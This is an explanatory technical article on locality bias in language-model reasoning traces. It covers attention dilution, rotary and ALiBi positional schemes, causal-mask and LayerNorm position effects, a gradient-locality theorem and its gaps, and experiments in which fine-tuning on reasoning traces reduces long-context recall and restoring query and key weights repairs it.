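# Locality bias in reasoning traces: why language models stop using information they found many steps earlier

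## How a model reads its own reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace often runs to thousands of words, and the model has to refer back to it whenever a later step depends on an earlier result. Locality bias is the tendency to give nearby text more attention or influence than its relevance to the current step warrants. Researchers study it mainly because it may cause carry-forward failures, in which a model works something out correctly and then drops, alters or ignores it later.

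*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The problem, which Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems/Problem 7* gives in full, is to maximize the real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z for a complex number z of absolute value 4. One of the open-weight reasoning models in the study substitutes z = 4(cosθ + i sinθ), which leaves the angle θ as the only unknown. It correctly finds that the real parts of the two terms are 300cosθ − 468sinθ and 24cosθ + 36sinθ, and copies all four pieces into one line to add them. It then combines the cosines correctly into 324cosθ, but omits +36sinθ and writes the sine total as −468sinθ.

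The largest value of a·cosθ + b·sinθ is √(a² + b²). The correct sum, 324cosθ − 432sinθ, has a maximum of 540. Without the 36, the maximum is about 569. The model writes that this number is not clean, reworks the problem, and gives 593 as its final answer. The abridged trace omits the steps that lead to 593.

In problem 7, the model had every piece of the solution, which distinguishes its error from a conceptual one. Xu and colleagues saw a conceptual error in problem 9 of the same competition, where a model assumed from the start that a rhombus had to line up with the axes. Every later step built on that wrong assumption, so the model lost no information along the way. Problem 7 illustrates a carry-forward failure very well, but it is poor evidence that distance caused the failure, because the missing term was in the line just above. Xu and colleagues attribute the slip to fixation on the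 larger term.

### Attention as a weighted lookup

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a symbol. At each step, the model takes the prompt and its own output so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it. Even easy questions can produce a lot of text. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 produced an average of 1,388 tokens when working on grade-school word problems.

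Attention is the operation that brings earlier tokens to bear on the next one. The standard form comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. For every token the model computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token stands for the information that would help at this point, the key of an earlier token for the kind of information found there, and the value for the content itself. The dot product of a query and a key gives a score, which is high when the two match. In compact form:

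Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and dₖ is the length of a key vector. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that training slows to a crawl. The softmax then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1.

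Suppose the AIME model is about to write the sine coefficient and can use only three earlier tokens, "−468", "36" and "324", with scores of 2, 1 and 0 (invented for easy arithmetic). The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output blends the three tokens' values in those proportions. If a fourth token, a stray "Wait", is added with a score of 1, the sum rises to 13.83 and the share of "36" falls to 0.20, although its score and usefulness haven't changed. This effect, called dilution, occurs because more tokens share a fixed total weight.

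So far this describes a single attention head. Each layer of a model runs many heads in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values, and later layers work on the output of earlier ones. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, has 28 layers of 24 heads (Dangal and Shakya, 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*), so it computes 672 separate sets of attention weights for every token it writes. Any statement that a model "attends to" some step describes an average over these sets or a selection from them. Since the dot product alone ignores word order, most models also use a positional encoding. This commonly rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that the score also depends on how far apart two tokens are.

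Because attention weights must sum to 1, a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to it, and it usually goes to the first token. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) examined the 4,096th token of 256 texts and found that the first token often took more than half of its attention in all but the two lowest layers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines an attention sink as a token that receives a great deal of attention but has very little content. Sinks may well be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that they keep a model from mixing information across tokens too much. Designers can also remove most of the effect. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite an experiment in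 which a small gate that lets a head output nothing cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

Sinks can distort measurements of how attention changes with distance. When Dangal and Shakya plotted attention against distance for Llama-3.2-1B, a token 100 places back seemed to receive more than three times as much attention as one 5 places back. They excluded that point because the token was the first in the text. Any curve of attention against distance needs the same care.

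### The text stays, in steps of various sizes

A standard transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token in memory until the answer is complete, and each new token can attend to any of them. When the +36sinθ dropped out of the AIME solution, the full term was still available to the model in two places. It is an open question whether a model uses the information available to it.

Some recent designs weaken that guarantee. Rizwan and colleagues report that in Kimi K3, a model with a window of one million tokens, 69 of the 93 layers carry a running state of fixed size, and only the other 24 can go back to individual earlier tokens. Those 69 layers can literally lose information from earlier in the text.

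Researchers measure distance in a long trace by grouping tokens into steps and counting the steps between the one being written and the one that holds the information. They divide traces differently, so a distance of ten steps can mean ten sentences in one study and ten changes of approach in another. Xu and colleagues cut mainly at sentence ends and line breaks, which typically gives 50 to 200 steps per trace. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts a new step only where the model writes "Alternatively". Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's line breaks do not reliably match units of thought, and instead sorted its traces into larger phases: a definition of the problem, a first attempt, rounds of reconsideration, and a final decision. In work on agents, which are models that act through tools such as a search engine, a step is usually one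 turn.

### Information in the prompt and information in the trace

A fact that a model needs late in its reasoning may come from the prompt, like the 75 and the 117 in the AIME problem, or from the model's own earlier reasoning, like the +36sinθ. Studies of "long context" often don't distinguish between the two, but there are signs that models handle them differently. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) measured how search agents distribute their attention at the start of each reasoning step. Their own earlier reasoning received 53.7% and tool results received 25.6%, even though the tool results were far longer.

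Recall tests show the same split. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, put a large dictionary in the prompt and found that models copied an entry much less reliably after solving a mathematics problem than when asked for it directly. Marjanović and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 choose a historical fact, solve ten competition problems and then restate the fact. It succeeded nearly 85% of the time when it had written a fact down at the start. The results are compatible because the models differ and a historical fact is far easier to reproduce than an arbitrary dictionary entry.

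The best-known finding about position concerns only information in the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10 to 30 documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, high when the document came first or last and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and at worst it was lower than with no documents at all. "Lost in the middle" is the name for this dependence on where a fact sits in the input. If only distance mattered, accuracy would be lowest when the answer was in the first document.

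For inputs of that size, the problem has largely faded. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 20 documents and found a gap of 2.1 points between the best and worst positions for GPT-5.2 in English. Most large models stayed within 5 points, with Arabic the main exception, and models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position effects. These results don't settle whether the problem persists within reasoning traces, because the long reasoning that reduces position effects in the input also puts more text between a result and its later use.

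### Three claims that run together

People discussing locality bias often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that attention decreases with distance, that it decreases more than relevance warrants, and that this decrease causes errors.

In three small models, Dangal and Shakya found that a token 80 places back received 82 to 92% less attention than a token 5 places back. Over longer stretches, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tracked attention from newly written tokens to the prompt in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. This attention shrank roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of tokens written since the prompt ended. A head that spread its attention evenly over all tokens would also produce a 1/t curve, so dilution is enough to explain the shape, without any preference for nearby text.

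Whether the fall in attention is excessive depends on whether the model still needed the old step, and often it didn't. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) describes two ordinary cases: the step was irrelevant to the answer, or a later step repeated its content and drew the attention instead. The AIME model had copied +36sinθ into its summing line, so it didn't need to return to the original derivation. Using the nearer copy may even be better. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) compared correct and wrong solutions to grade-school problems by an 8-billion-parameter model. Early in the answer, attention to the model's own restatement of the question was higher in the correct solutions, while attention to the original question was higher in the wrong ones. Models also attend to older text. In the correct solutions that *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) mapped, attention moved forward through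 the trace as the model wrote its answer, with repeated returns to key points.

The claim that fading attention causes models to stop using earlier information matters most in practice and is the hardest to establish. Dangal and Shakya tried to test it by raising the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they had reason to think help a model retain context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but prediction showed no net gain. How quickly a model's attention decayed also did not predict how well it recalled facts. These results show that attention can fall steeply without being what limits the model. They do not settle the question for long reasoning, because the models had at most about 3 billion parameters, the distances were under 100 tokens, and the test boosted attention to words like "of" and "the" rather than to the facts in question.

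Liao and colleagues give another reason to doubt that models stop using early steps. On competition problems, final-answer accuracy was on average 40% lower when the first step of a trace pointed to a wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one. Early steps apparently still affect the final answer, although they may do so through later steps that repeat them. Xu and colleagues present evidence for the opposite view, but they call the causal link "suggestive rather than formally proved".

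Different kinds of evidence support different claims. Theory and training experiments explain why attention would favour nearby text. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the attention weight on a target token falls as the context grows, and *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) derives that training on reasoning traces mostly strengthens short-range links. Attention measurements show that attention to earlier text falls, but they can show that it falls too far only if relevance is measured independently of attention. Comparisons of correct and failed traces, including maps of influence between steps, show that this fall correlates with errors. Recall tests show whether a model can still produce a fact, but not why. To establish causation, researchers have to intervene. They can delete or edit earlier text to see whether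 later steps depend on it, and a repair that changes only attention comes closest to a direct test.

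## Theory: what the architecture does to distant tokens

Attention can favour nearby text, or appear to, before a model is trained on reasoning data. The softmax, the positional encoding, the causal mask and the rescaling between layers all affect how much weight a distant token can get, though not all in the same direction.

### Dilution

How much dilution matters depends on how far the needed token outscores the rest. Suppose a head needs one token out of L, and every other token scores μ points lower. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the target's exponential gives the target's weight:

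a = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)e^(−μ))

A large lead of μ = 8 gives the target e⁸, or about 2,980, times the weight of any single competitor. The target's share of the total weight is about 0.75 in a text of 1,000 tokens, but it falls to 0.23 at 10,000 tokens and 0.09 at 32,000. A head can compensate with a bigger lead, and μ has to rise by only about 0.69 each time the text doubles to hold the weight constant. Keeping the weight at 0.75 at 32,000 tokens takes a lead of 11.5.

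Tokens that resemble the target reduce its attention weight far more than unrelated tokens do. Fifty tokens that score only 2 points lower than the target cut its weight to 0.13, a larger reduction than 10,000 unrelated tokens cause. A long trace on a single problem can easily contain such tokens, for example the same coefficient from an abandoned attempt.

In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut tested the formula on a model with one layer and one head that had to copy the token K places before the last one. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on up to 48. They prove that the formula gives a minimum for the target's attention weight, a, when μ is the target's lead over its closest competitor. The exact law replaces e^(−μ) with an average over all competitors, most of which score lower than the closest one. If that average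 stays steady, 1/a should rise linearly with the sequence length, L. It roughly did, with R² values of 0.914, 0.926 and 0.943 for K = 1, 2 and 3 (1 would be a perfect fit). For K = 3, the slope corresponds to a uniform lead of about 4.6.

The head's highest weight stayed on the correct position at every length and in every run, but accuracy for K = 1 still fell from 1.00 at 12 tokens to 0.83 at 48. A head can give the correct token more weight than any other token, yet too little to retrieve its information reliably.

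Dilution differs from locality bias because it depends on L, the total number of tokens in the text, and not on how far back a token is. Two tokens with equal scores, one 10 places back and the other 10,000, get equal weights however long the text becomes. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare near and distant tokens at the same text length.

### Rotary encoding and the claim that it decays

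Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which most current models use, makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position.

In a head with a single pair that turns by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per token, a query at position 100 turns by 10 radians and a key at position 90 by 9, so the angle between them changes by 1 radian. Positions 1,000 and 990 give the same change, because it depends only on the distance between the tokens. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If both arrows have length 2 and pointed the same way before turning, their score at distance x is 4cos(0.1x). The score is 4 at distance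 0, 3.5 at distance 5, 2.2 at distance 10 and almost −4 at distance 31. It returns to about 4 at distance 63, where the angle between the arrows is about a full turn.

A real head has dozens of pairs and adds up their cosines. In the original design, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. If all the pairs line up at distance zero, the total is highest there. At greater distances, the cosines of the fast pairs differ in sign and largely cancel, so the total falls, though unevenly. Su and colleagues presented this decay as desirable for natural language, and it became a standard argument for the method.

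Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, object that the decay depends on queries and keys being aligned at distance 0. If the key in the example starts 1 radian out of alignment, in the direction that rotation corrects, its score is 2.2 at distance 0 and rises to 4 at distance 10 before it falls. They prove that for any query and any distance, some key makes attention peak at exactly that distance. They also prove that random queries and keys have an expected score of zero at every distance, so their average score does not decay. The random case is weak evidence about trained models, but training can produce misaligned keys. In Singh, Mishra and Raut's copying model, training offset the average query and key from each other by close to the angle that makes attention peak two or three tokens back.

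Barbero and colleagues then measured how much of the length of the queries and keys in Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, falls in each pair. This sets an upper limit on what the pair can contribute to a score. In every layer the slowest pairs had the largest share, and the researchers suspect that these pairs carry meaning. A pair that turns by 1/10,000 radian per token loses 0.5% of its score over 1,000 tokens and 46% over 10,000. Llama 3's slowest pairs turn at about a fiftieth of that speed and lose almost nothing over either distance. So in traces of a few thousand tokens, the rotation barely weakens the part of the score that these models seem to use most for matching content.

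A few of Gemma's heads rely on the fastest pairs instead, and these heads can be extremely local. One head in the first layer attends to the previous token, whatever that token is. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without positional encoding cannot form this pattern. Rotary encoding makes such heads possible, and their number depends on training.

Distance can also make a relevant key score lower than a distractor without any decay. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) study semantic reversal, where position alone changes which of two keys scores higher. Suppose a relevant key gets 3 points from a slow pair and 2 from the fastest pair, while a distractor gets 4 from the slow pair alone. When both keys are at distance zero, the relevant key scores 5 and the distractor 4. When both are three tokens further back, the fastest pair has made nearly half a turn and contributes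 −2, so the relevant key scores 1 and the distractor still scores 4.

Removing the fast pairs would prevent such reversals, but the head could then no longer tell neighbouring positions apart. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, any single comparison between two keys has a maximum context length beyond which one of these problems must occur. The proof covers one head in one layer and works with the actual queries and keys of trained models. Across 49 long-context task settings, reasoning tasks mostly showed reversal, while retrieval tasks mostly showed confusion between neighbouring positions. If reversals cause some carry-forward failures, a uniform boost to distant text would not necessarily fix them, because the distractor may be as far away as the fact.

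### ALiBi, a built-in preference for recent text

The clearest case of locality by design is ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, which Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) proposed in *Train Short, Test Long*. It rotates nothing and simply subtracts a penalty from every score:

score = q·k − m × distance

Each head has its own slope m, which stays fixed throughout training. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Because the softmax takes the exponential of each score, the penalty multiplies a token's weight, relative to the current token's, by e^(−m × distance). In the head with the largest slope, a token 10 places back keeps 0.7% of the relative weight it would have without the penalty, while in the head with the smallest slope, a token 1,000 places back keeps 2%. At 10,000 places, the penalty is 39 points even in the head with the smallest slope, about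 five times the generous lead of 8 in the dilution example.

The penalty is the same whether or not a token is relevant, so it is locality bias by definition, and Press and colleagues describe an "inductive bias towards recency". They wanted a model that could handle longer texts than it had trained on. With ALiBi, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 1,024 tokens at a time predicted texts of 2,048 tokens as well as a conventional model trained on the full length.

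Part of the benefit may come from limiting the dilution of attention. With a slope of 1/256 and equal content scores, the total weight of all tokens never exceeds about 257 times the weight of the current token, however long the text becomes. Nearby tokens keep most of their share of attention as the text grows because distant tokens receive so little.

In the copying task, Singh, Mishra and Raut's model with ALiBi was right about 97% of the time when the target was one place back, but only 11 to 13% of the time when it was two places back, because the head kept selecting the adjacent token. Guessing would give 5%. The version with rotary encoding learned to copy from both distances. Since most current models use rotary encoding, ALiBi's penalty cannot explain their behaviour, but it shows what an architectural locality bias would look like.

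### The causal mask favours the start of the text

A model can have a position bias without any positional encoding. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes positional encoding, which represents order, from position bias, which comes from how the architecture processes that order. Much of the theory concerns the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

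*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that stacking masked layers favours the first token. For example, if each of three tokens attends evenly to everything the mask allows, then after one layer the first token makes up half of the second token's content and a third of the third's. The second layer averages these mixtures, so the first token's share of the third token rises to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61%. After another layer it is 79%. The first token can attend only to itself, so its content never changes while it spreads into the others.

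The theorem extends this to uneven attention. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so some of the first token's content gets through at every layer, and its share of every later token approaches 100% as layers are added. The proof assumes that query and key weights stay below a fixed limit, which keeps every attention weight from shrinking towards zero, and that the combined effect of the value weights stays bounded. It also assumes a model made only of attention, with one head per layer. This leaves out two parts of a real transformer, the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and a rescaling step called LayerNorm. It also leaves out residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output and so help a token keep its own content. No working model could reach the theorem's limit, where every token would carry the same content.

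An attention plot does not show the share in this theorem, which adds up influence over all layers. In the three-token example, each layer's attention is even, so a plot would show no bias.

Attention within each layer can decrease with distance even while the combined influence across layers increases. Wu and colleagues add ALiBi's penalty to the mask, so that attention decays with distance in every layer. Information from a token x places back can arrive by many routes, stopping at different tokens along the way. Every route has the same total penalty, e^(−mx), because its hops add up to x, but the number of routes grows with x. Apart from constant factors, the combined influence peaks at a distance of t/(e^m − 1), where t is the number of layers and m is the slope of the penalty. With 32 layers and a slope of 1/2, the peak is about 49 tokens back, even though each layer's penalty reduces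 the weight by 39% for every extra token of distance.

They find a similar trade-off for rotary encoding, but only by assuming that the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions alone determines the attention score and that queries and keys start out nearly aligned. Rotary scores do decay with distance under those conditions. The more useful lesson for reasoning traces is that an early step need not lose influence as attention to it falls, because later tokens can pass its content on.

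### LayerNorm can turn the bias around

Real transformers usually give more attention to recent tokens, which the theorem about the first token does not explain. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, trace the difference to LayerNorm, which brings every token's vector to roughly the same length before each attention layer. Their model has no positional encoding, no learned weights, no feed-forward layers and, at first, no residual connections. Its token vectors are random, with so many dimensions d that any two are almost perpendicular. The proof runs as follows:

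1. In the first layer, a token's score with itself is √d, and its score with any other token is about 0. Token i therefore outputs e^√d parts of its own vector and one part of each earlier vector, all divided by the total number of parts, e^√d + i − 1.
2. In the second layer, scores depend on how much two outputs overlap. Token i and an earlier token j have in common j's own vector and the j − 1 vectors before it. A later j has more in common with i, but its output also has a larger total to divide by. The two effects cancel exactly, so without LayerNorm every earlier token gets the same score.
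3. The output of a later token averages more vectors that point in different directions, which makes it shorter. LayerNorm stretches it back to the common length and thereby raises its score, so the nearer token wins.

When token vectors are random and unrelated, the resulting bias is very small. For d = 64, moving one token closer raises a score of about 0.003 by roughly one part in 3,000. But token vectors in trained models tend to share a common direction, and adding a shared direction to the random vectors makes the bias much stronger.

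Kim and colleagues measured it in ten million simulations with ten tokens each. They report recency probability, which is how often the nearer of two earlier tokens gets the higher score. A value of 0.5 means no bias, and a value near 0 means the farther one almost always scores higher. In the rows with a shared direction, any two token vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

| Simulated model | d = 16, layer 2 | d = 16, layer 4 | d = 64, layer 2 | d = 64, layer 4 |
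|---|---|---|---|---|
| No LayerNorm, unrelated vectors | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| LayerNorm, unrelated vectors | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LayerNorm, shared direction | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| LayerNorm, shared direction, residual connections | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Without LayerNorm, the fourth layer favours early tokens almost without exception, which fits the result of Wu and colleagues. The two proofs are therefore compatible. They describe models with different parts and measure different things, since one adds up influence over all layers and the other compares scores within a single layer. Residual connections weaken the recency bias because they add back some of each token's own vector, which other tokens don't share.

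Greater width weakens the effect more. At d = 256 the second-layer figure is only 0.502, with or without residual connections, and at d = 1,024 it is 0.500. Kim and colleagues argue that in a model with many heads, the size of one head takes the place of d. Llama 3 has heads of 128 dimensions and Gemma 7B has heads of 256, so LayerNorm's contribution in the second layer of such models is probably slight. The effect grows with depth in the narrower models, but the simulations of the wider ones stop at layer 2. Recency probability measures how often the nearer token scores higher, not by how much. Kim and colleagues did not study how the effect combines with rotary encoding, or whether it changes a model's performance.

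### Training can override the architecture

The proofs about the mask and LayerNorm hold only for weights within fixed limits or for no learned weights. They can show the direction of a design's bias when nothing counteracts it, but learned queries and keys also affect the attention scores and can outweigh that bias.

Wu and colleagues observed both effects when they trained small attention-only networks to look up a label among eight items. When the answer's position in the training data was random, deeper networks were biased towards earlier items, as their theory predicts. ALiBi and rotary encoding both shifted the bias towards recent items, and ALiBi had the stronger effect. When the training data favoured the first and last positions, networks with rotary encoding learned both biases and were less accurate when the answer was in the middle.

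Training can produce opposite biases in the same architecture. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models trained to recall the whole list in any order tended to start from its beginning, while models trained to recall only the last few items did best on the items nearest the end.

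These results come from short lists and small models, but they show that a trained model's bias cannot be predicted from its architecture alone. This applies even more to reasoning models, which are trained further on long traces. If that training mostly strengthens short-range links, as *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* derives, it could create a locality bias that rotary encoding and LayerNorm do not impose.

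## Training experiments: how reasoning data teaches short-range attention

Step-by-step reasoning may work because training text is local, meaning that closely related facts tend to appear together. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but a page on a country rarely gives the climate of its capital. A model that answers directly must connect two facts that rarely appear together in its training text. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two familiar connections instead, from France to Paris and from Paris to its climate.

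The same thing happens in a chain of three variables, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, where B matches A 90% of the time and C matches B 90% of the time. When A is 1, C is also 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model that has seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C, has no data for a direct estimate and might guess 0.5. Even if it has learned each link imperfectly, as 0.8 instead of 0.9, going through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is closer to 0.82. Prystawski and colleagues prove that this advantage holds for chains of any length, provided that training pushes the model's estimates towards even odds wherever it has no data.

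They then trained small transformers on samples from networks of 100 linked variables and tested them on pairs that never appeared together in training. When each sample showed a cluster of closely linked variables, models that wrote out intermediate variables estimated these pairs much better than models that answered directly. Writing out intermediate variables barely helped when each sample showed nearly all the variables. When the clusters did not match the real links, the models never learned reliable steps to chain together. A model trained to answer directly on samples of all the variables, including the test pairs, needed over three times as much training to match the model that reasoned from local data.

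"Local" here means that related facts appear in the same training sample, not that they sit next to each other in it. Each sample listed its variables in random order, so training did little to favor attention to nearby tokens. Longer traces were not clearly less accurate. This kind of locality can make reasoning work without biasing the model's attention toward nearby tokens.

### From local steps to a training signal

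*Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, links local reasoning steps to attention. Zhou and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on reasoning traces weakens a model's ability to find information far back in a text. This fine-tuning, a common way to produce a reasoning model, trains an existing model to predict worked solutions token by token.

They treat a trace as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. Each token comes from a hidden reasoning state, such as "expanding a bracket" or "checking a sign". Suppose there are two states, and the chain has a 99.5% chance of staying in the same state at each token. The current state is then a good predictor of the state ten tokens later, but almost useless for predicting the state a thousand tokens later. The correlation between the current state and a later one is multiplied by a constant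 factor, ρ, with every token, and in this example ρ is 0.99.

Training changes a model's weights according to a gradient, which measures how much the prediction error, or loss, would change if a given number in the model changed slightly. For the attention score between the current token and an earlier one, the gradient is:

∂L/∂s = a · G · (v − v̄)

Here L is the loss, s is the score, a is the attention weight on the earlier token, and v is that token's value. The head outputs v̄, a blend of values, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output.

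In the AIME example, the token "36" had an attention weight of 0.24. Suppose its value is 1 and the other tokens' values are 0, so the blended output is 0.24, and that raising the output by one unit would cut the loss by one unit. The gradient for the token's score is then 0.24 × (−1) × (1 − 0.24), or about −0.18, so training raises the score. If dilution had reduced the weight of "36" to 0.001, the gradient would be only about −0.001, and training would barely change the score even though the token was just as useful.

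The gradient locality theorem states that the average size of this gradient at a token distance of τ is at most

C · e^(−τ/W)

where C is a constant and W, the reach of the training signal in tokens, equals −1/ln ρ. For ρ = 0.99, W is about 100. The limit falls to 90% of its starting value at 10 tokens, 37% at 100, 0.7% at 500 and 0.005% at 1,000.

Query and key weights affect a model's output only through attention scores, so distant pairs of tokens contribute little to their training. But the same weights score both near and distant pairs, so an update that helps a head find something 20 tokens back also changes how it scores tokens 20,000 back, and hardly any training signal corrects the damage. Value weights don't affect the scores, and each token's value gets a training signal however long the text is, because the token also attends to itself. Zhou and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning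 on traces improves what a head extracts from tokens but damages its ability to find distant ones.

### Gaps in the theorem

The proof does not establish the theorem as stated. The theorem is about the average size of the gradient, but the proof bounds the signed average, in which positive and negative values cancel. A gradient that is +1 half the time and −1 half the time has a signed average of 0 but an average size of 1. The proof also assumes that the model's errors average out to zero in any given context. That assumption makes the signed average zero at every distance, so the proof cannot show that distant pairs get less training signal than near ones.

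The Markov assumption is also hard to reconcile with traces that reuse old results, because it allows a coefficient from 2,000 tokens ago to affect the next token only if the current state still records it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a chain with a longer memory can be rewritten as a one-step chain with more states. The mathematics still holds, but a state that recorded every result in use could last as long as the derivation, and W might then be thousands of tokens.

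Zhou and colleagues first measured self-similarity, meaning how much more likely a token is to reappear at a given distance than by chance. It decayed over a characteristic distance of about 172 tokens in reasoning text and 115 in general prose, probably because mathematics keeps repeating the same symbols. At those rates, 5.5% of the initial self-similarity remains at 500 tokens in reasoning text and 1.3% in prose.

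By this measure reasoning text is less local than prose, which does not fit the theory well. The same ρ limits both self-similarity and the gradient, so the theory alone would let the gradient reach further in reasoning text. Zhou and colleagues measured the gradient in HypeNet-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and found that it also decayed roughly exponentially. Their explanation depends on the gradient fading before self-similarity does. At some distances the text would then still refer back, but training would no longer strengthen the attention needed to follow the reference. They expect the same erosion in ordinary pretraining, but more slowly, because the mismatch between the gradient and self-similarity is smaller there.

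This is plausible, but the theorem does not predict the mismatch. The attention weight is also a factor in the gradient, so part of the measured decay may reflect attention already concentrated on nearby tokens.

### Recall before and after fine-tuning

HypeNet is a hybrid model converted from an ordinary transformer. As in Kimi K3, most of its layers carry only a running state, and about a quarter keep full attention. Zhou and colleagues trained versions with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on mathematical traces for 100 steps, with texts of up to 16,384 tokens. They fine-tuned another hybrid, Jet-Nemotron-2B, in the same way.

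They measured recall with needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model must find a fact in a long, mostly irrelevant text. The tests had three levels of difficulty and ran up to 256K tokens. All four models stayed close to 100% on the easiest level. The table gives their results on the two harder levels at 256K tokens and their average scores on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Each cell shows the percentage before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and after a repair called QK-Restore.

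| Model | Middle level, 256K | Hardest level, 256K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-2B | 56.2 → 41.8 → 40.8 | 23.4 → 10.6 → 30.2 | 4.7 → 34.4 → 33.7 |
| HypeNet-5B | 93.4 → 83.6 → 85.4 | 75.2 → 65.4 → 76.4 | 4.7 → 49.3 → 48.7 |
| HypeNet-9B | 67.2 → 9.4 → 19.6 | 52.0 → 22.8 → 42.6 | 17.6 → 39.8 → 37.6 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 22.2 → 11.6 → 7.6 | 40.6 → 27.8 → 34.0 | 37.5 → 49.4 → 49.0 |

Fine-tuning reduced recall at 256K in every case, with the largest fall in HypeNet-9B, from 67.2% to 9.4%. The same model's recall at 32K improved, from 64.2% to 89.0% on the middle level and from 53.0% to 98.2% on the hardest. This pattern is consistent with damage that grows with distance, but not with general forgetting.

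Training on ordinary instructions and answers, without reasoning traces, did not damage recall. After that training, HypeNet-9B's score on the hardest level at 256K rose from 52.0% to 86.8%. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning by itself damages recall. It does not confirm the proposed mechanism, because the theorem would apply to any text with the assumed structure, and instruction data does not obviously contain more long-range references than reasoning traces do.

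Training on traces from OpenThoughts-3, a reasoning dataset that Zhou and colleagues used to test the effect beyond mathematics, gave less consistent results. HypeNet-9B again lost recall, falling from 67.2% to 22.4% on the middle level at 256K. HypeNet-5B fell from 93.4% to 89.6% on that level but rose from 75.2% to 91.4% on the hardest. QK-Restore then lowered its score on the hardest level to 79.4%, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as a recovery.

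### Restoring the old query and key weights

QK-Restore requires no training. It replaces the query and key weights in the fine-tuned model's full-attention layers with those from before fine-tuning, and leaves all other weights unchanged. If the damage is in how attention heads select tokens, this should restore recall while keeping most of the gain in mathematics.

This is largely what happened. All four models recovered at least part of their loss on the hardest level at 256K. HypeNet-5B's recall there rose from 65.4% to 76.4%, slightly above its original 75.2%, while its MATH500 score fell by only 0.6 points. On the middle level, the repair helped the two larger models a little and made both 2-billion-parameter models slightly worse.

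Experiments on HypeNet-2B help to locate the damage. On the middle level at 128K, fine-tuning had lowered its recall from 88.0% to 48.4%:

| Weights restored after fine-tuning | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 48.4% |
| Queries and keys | 83.2% |
| Queries only | 79.0% |
| Keys only | 71.6% |
| Values only | 36.6% |

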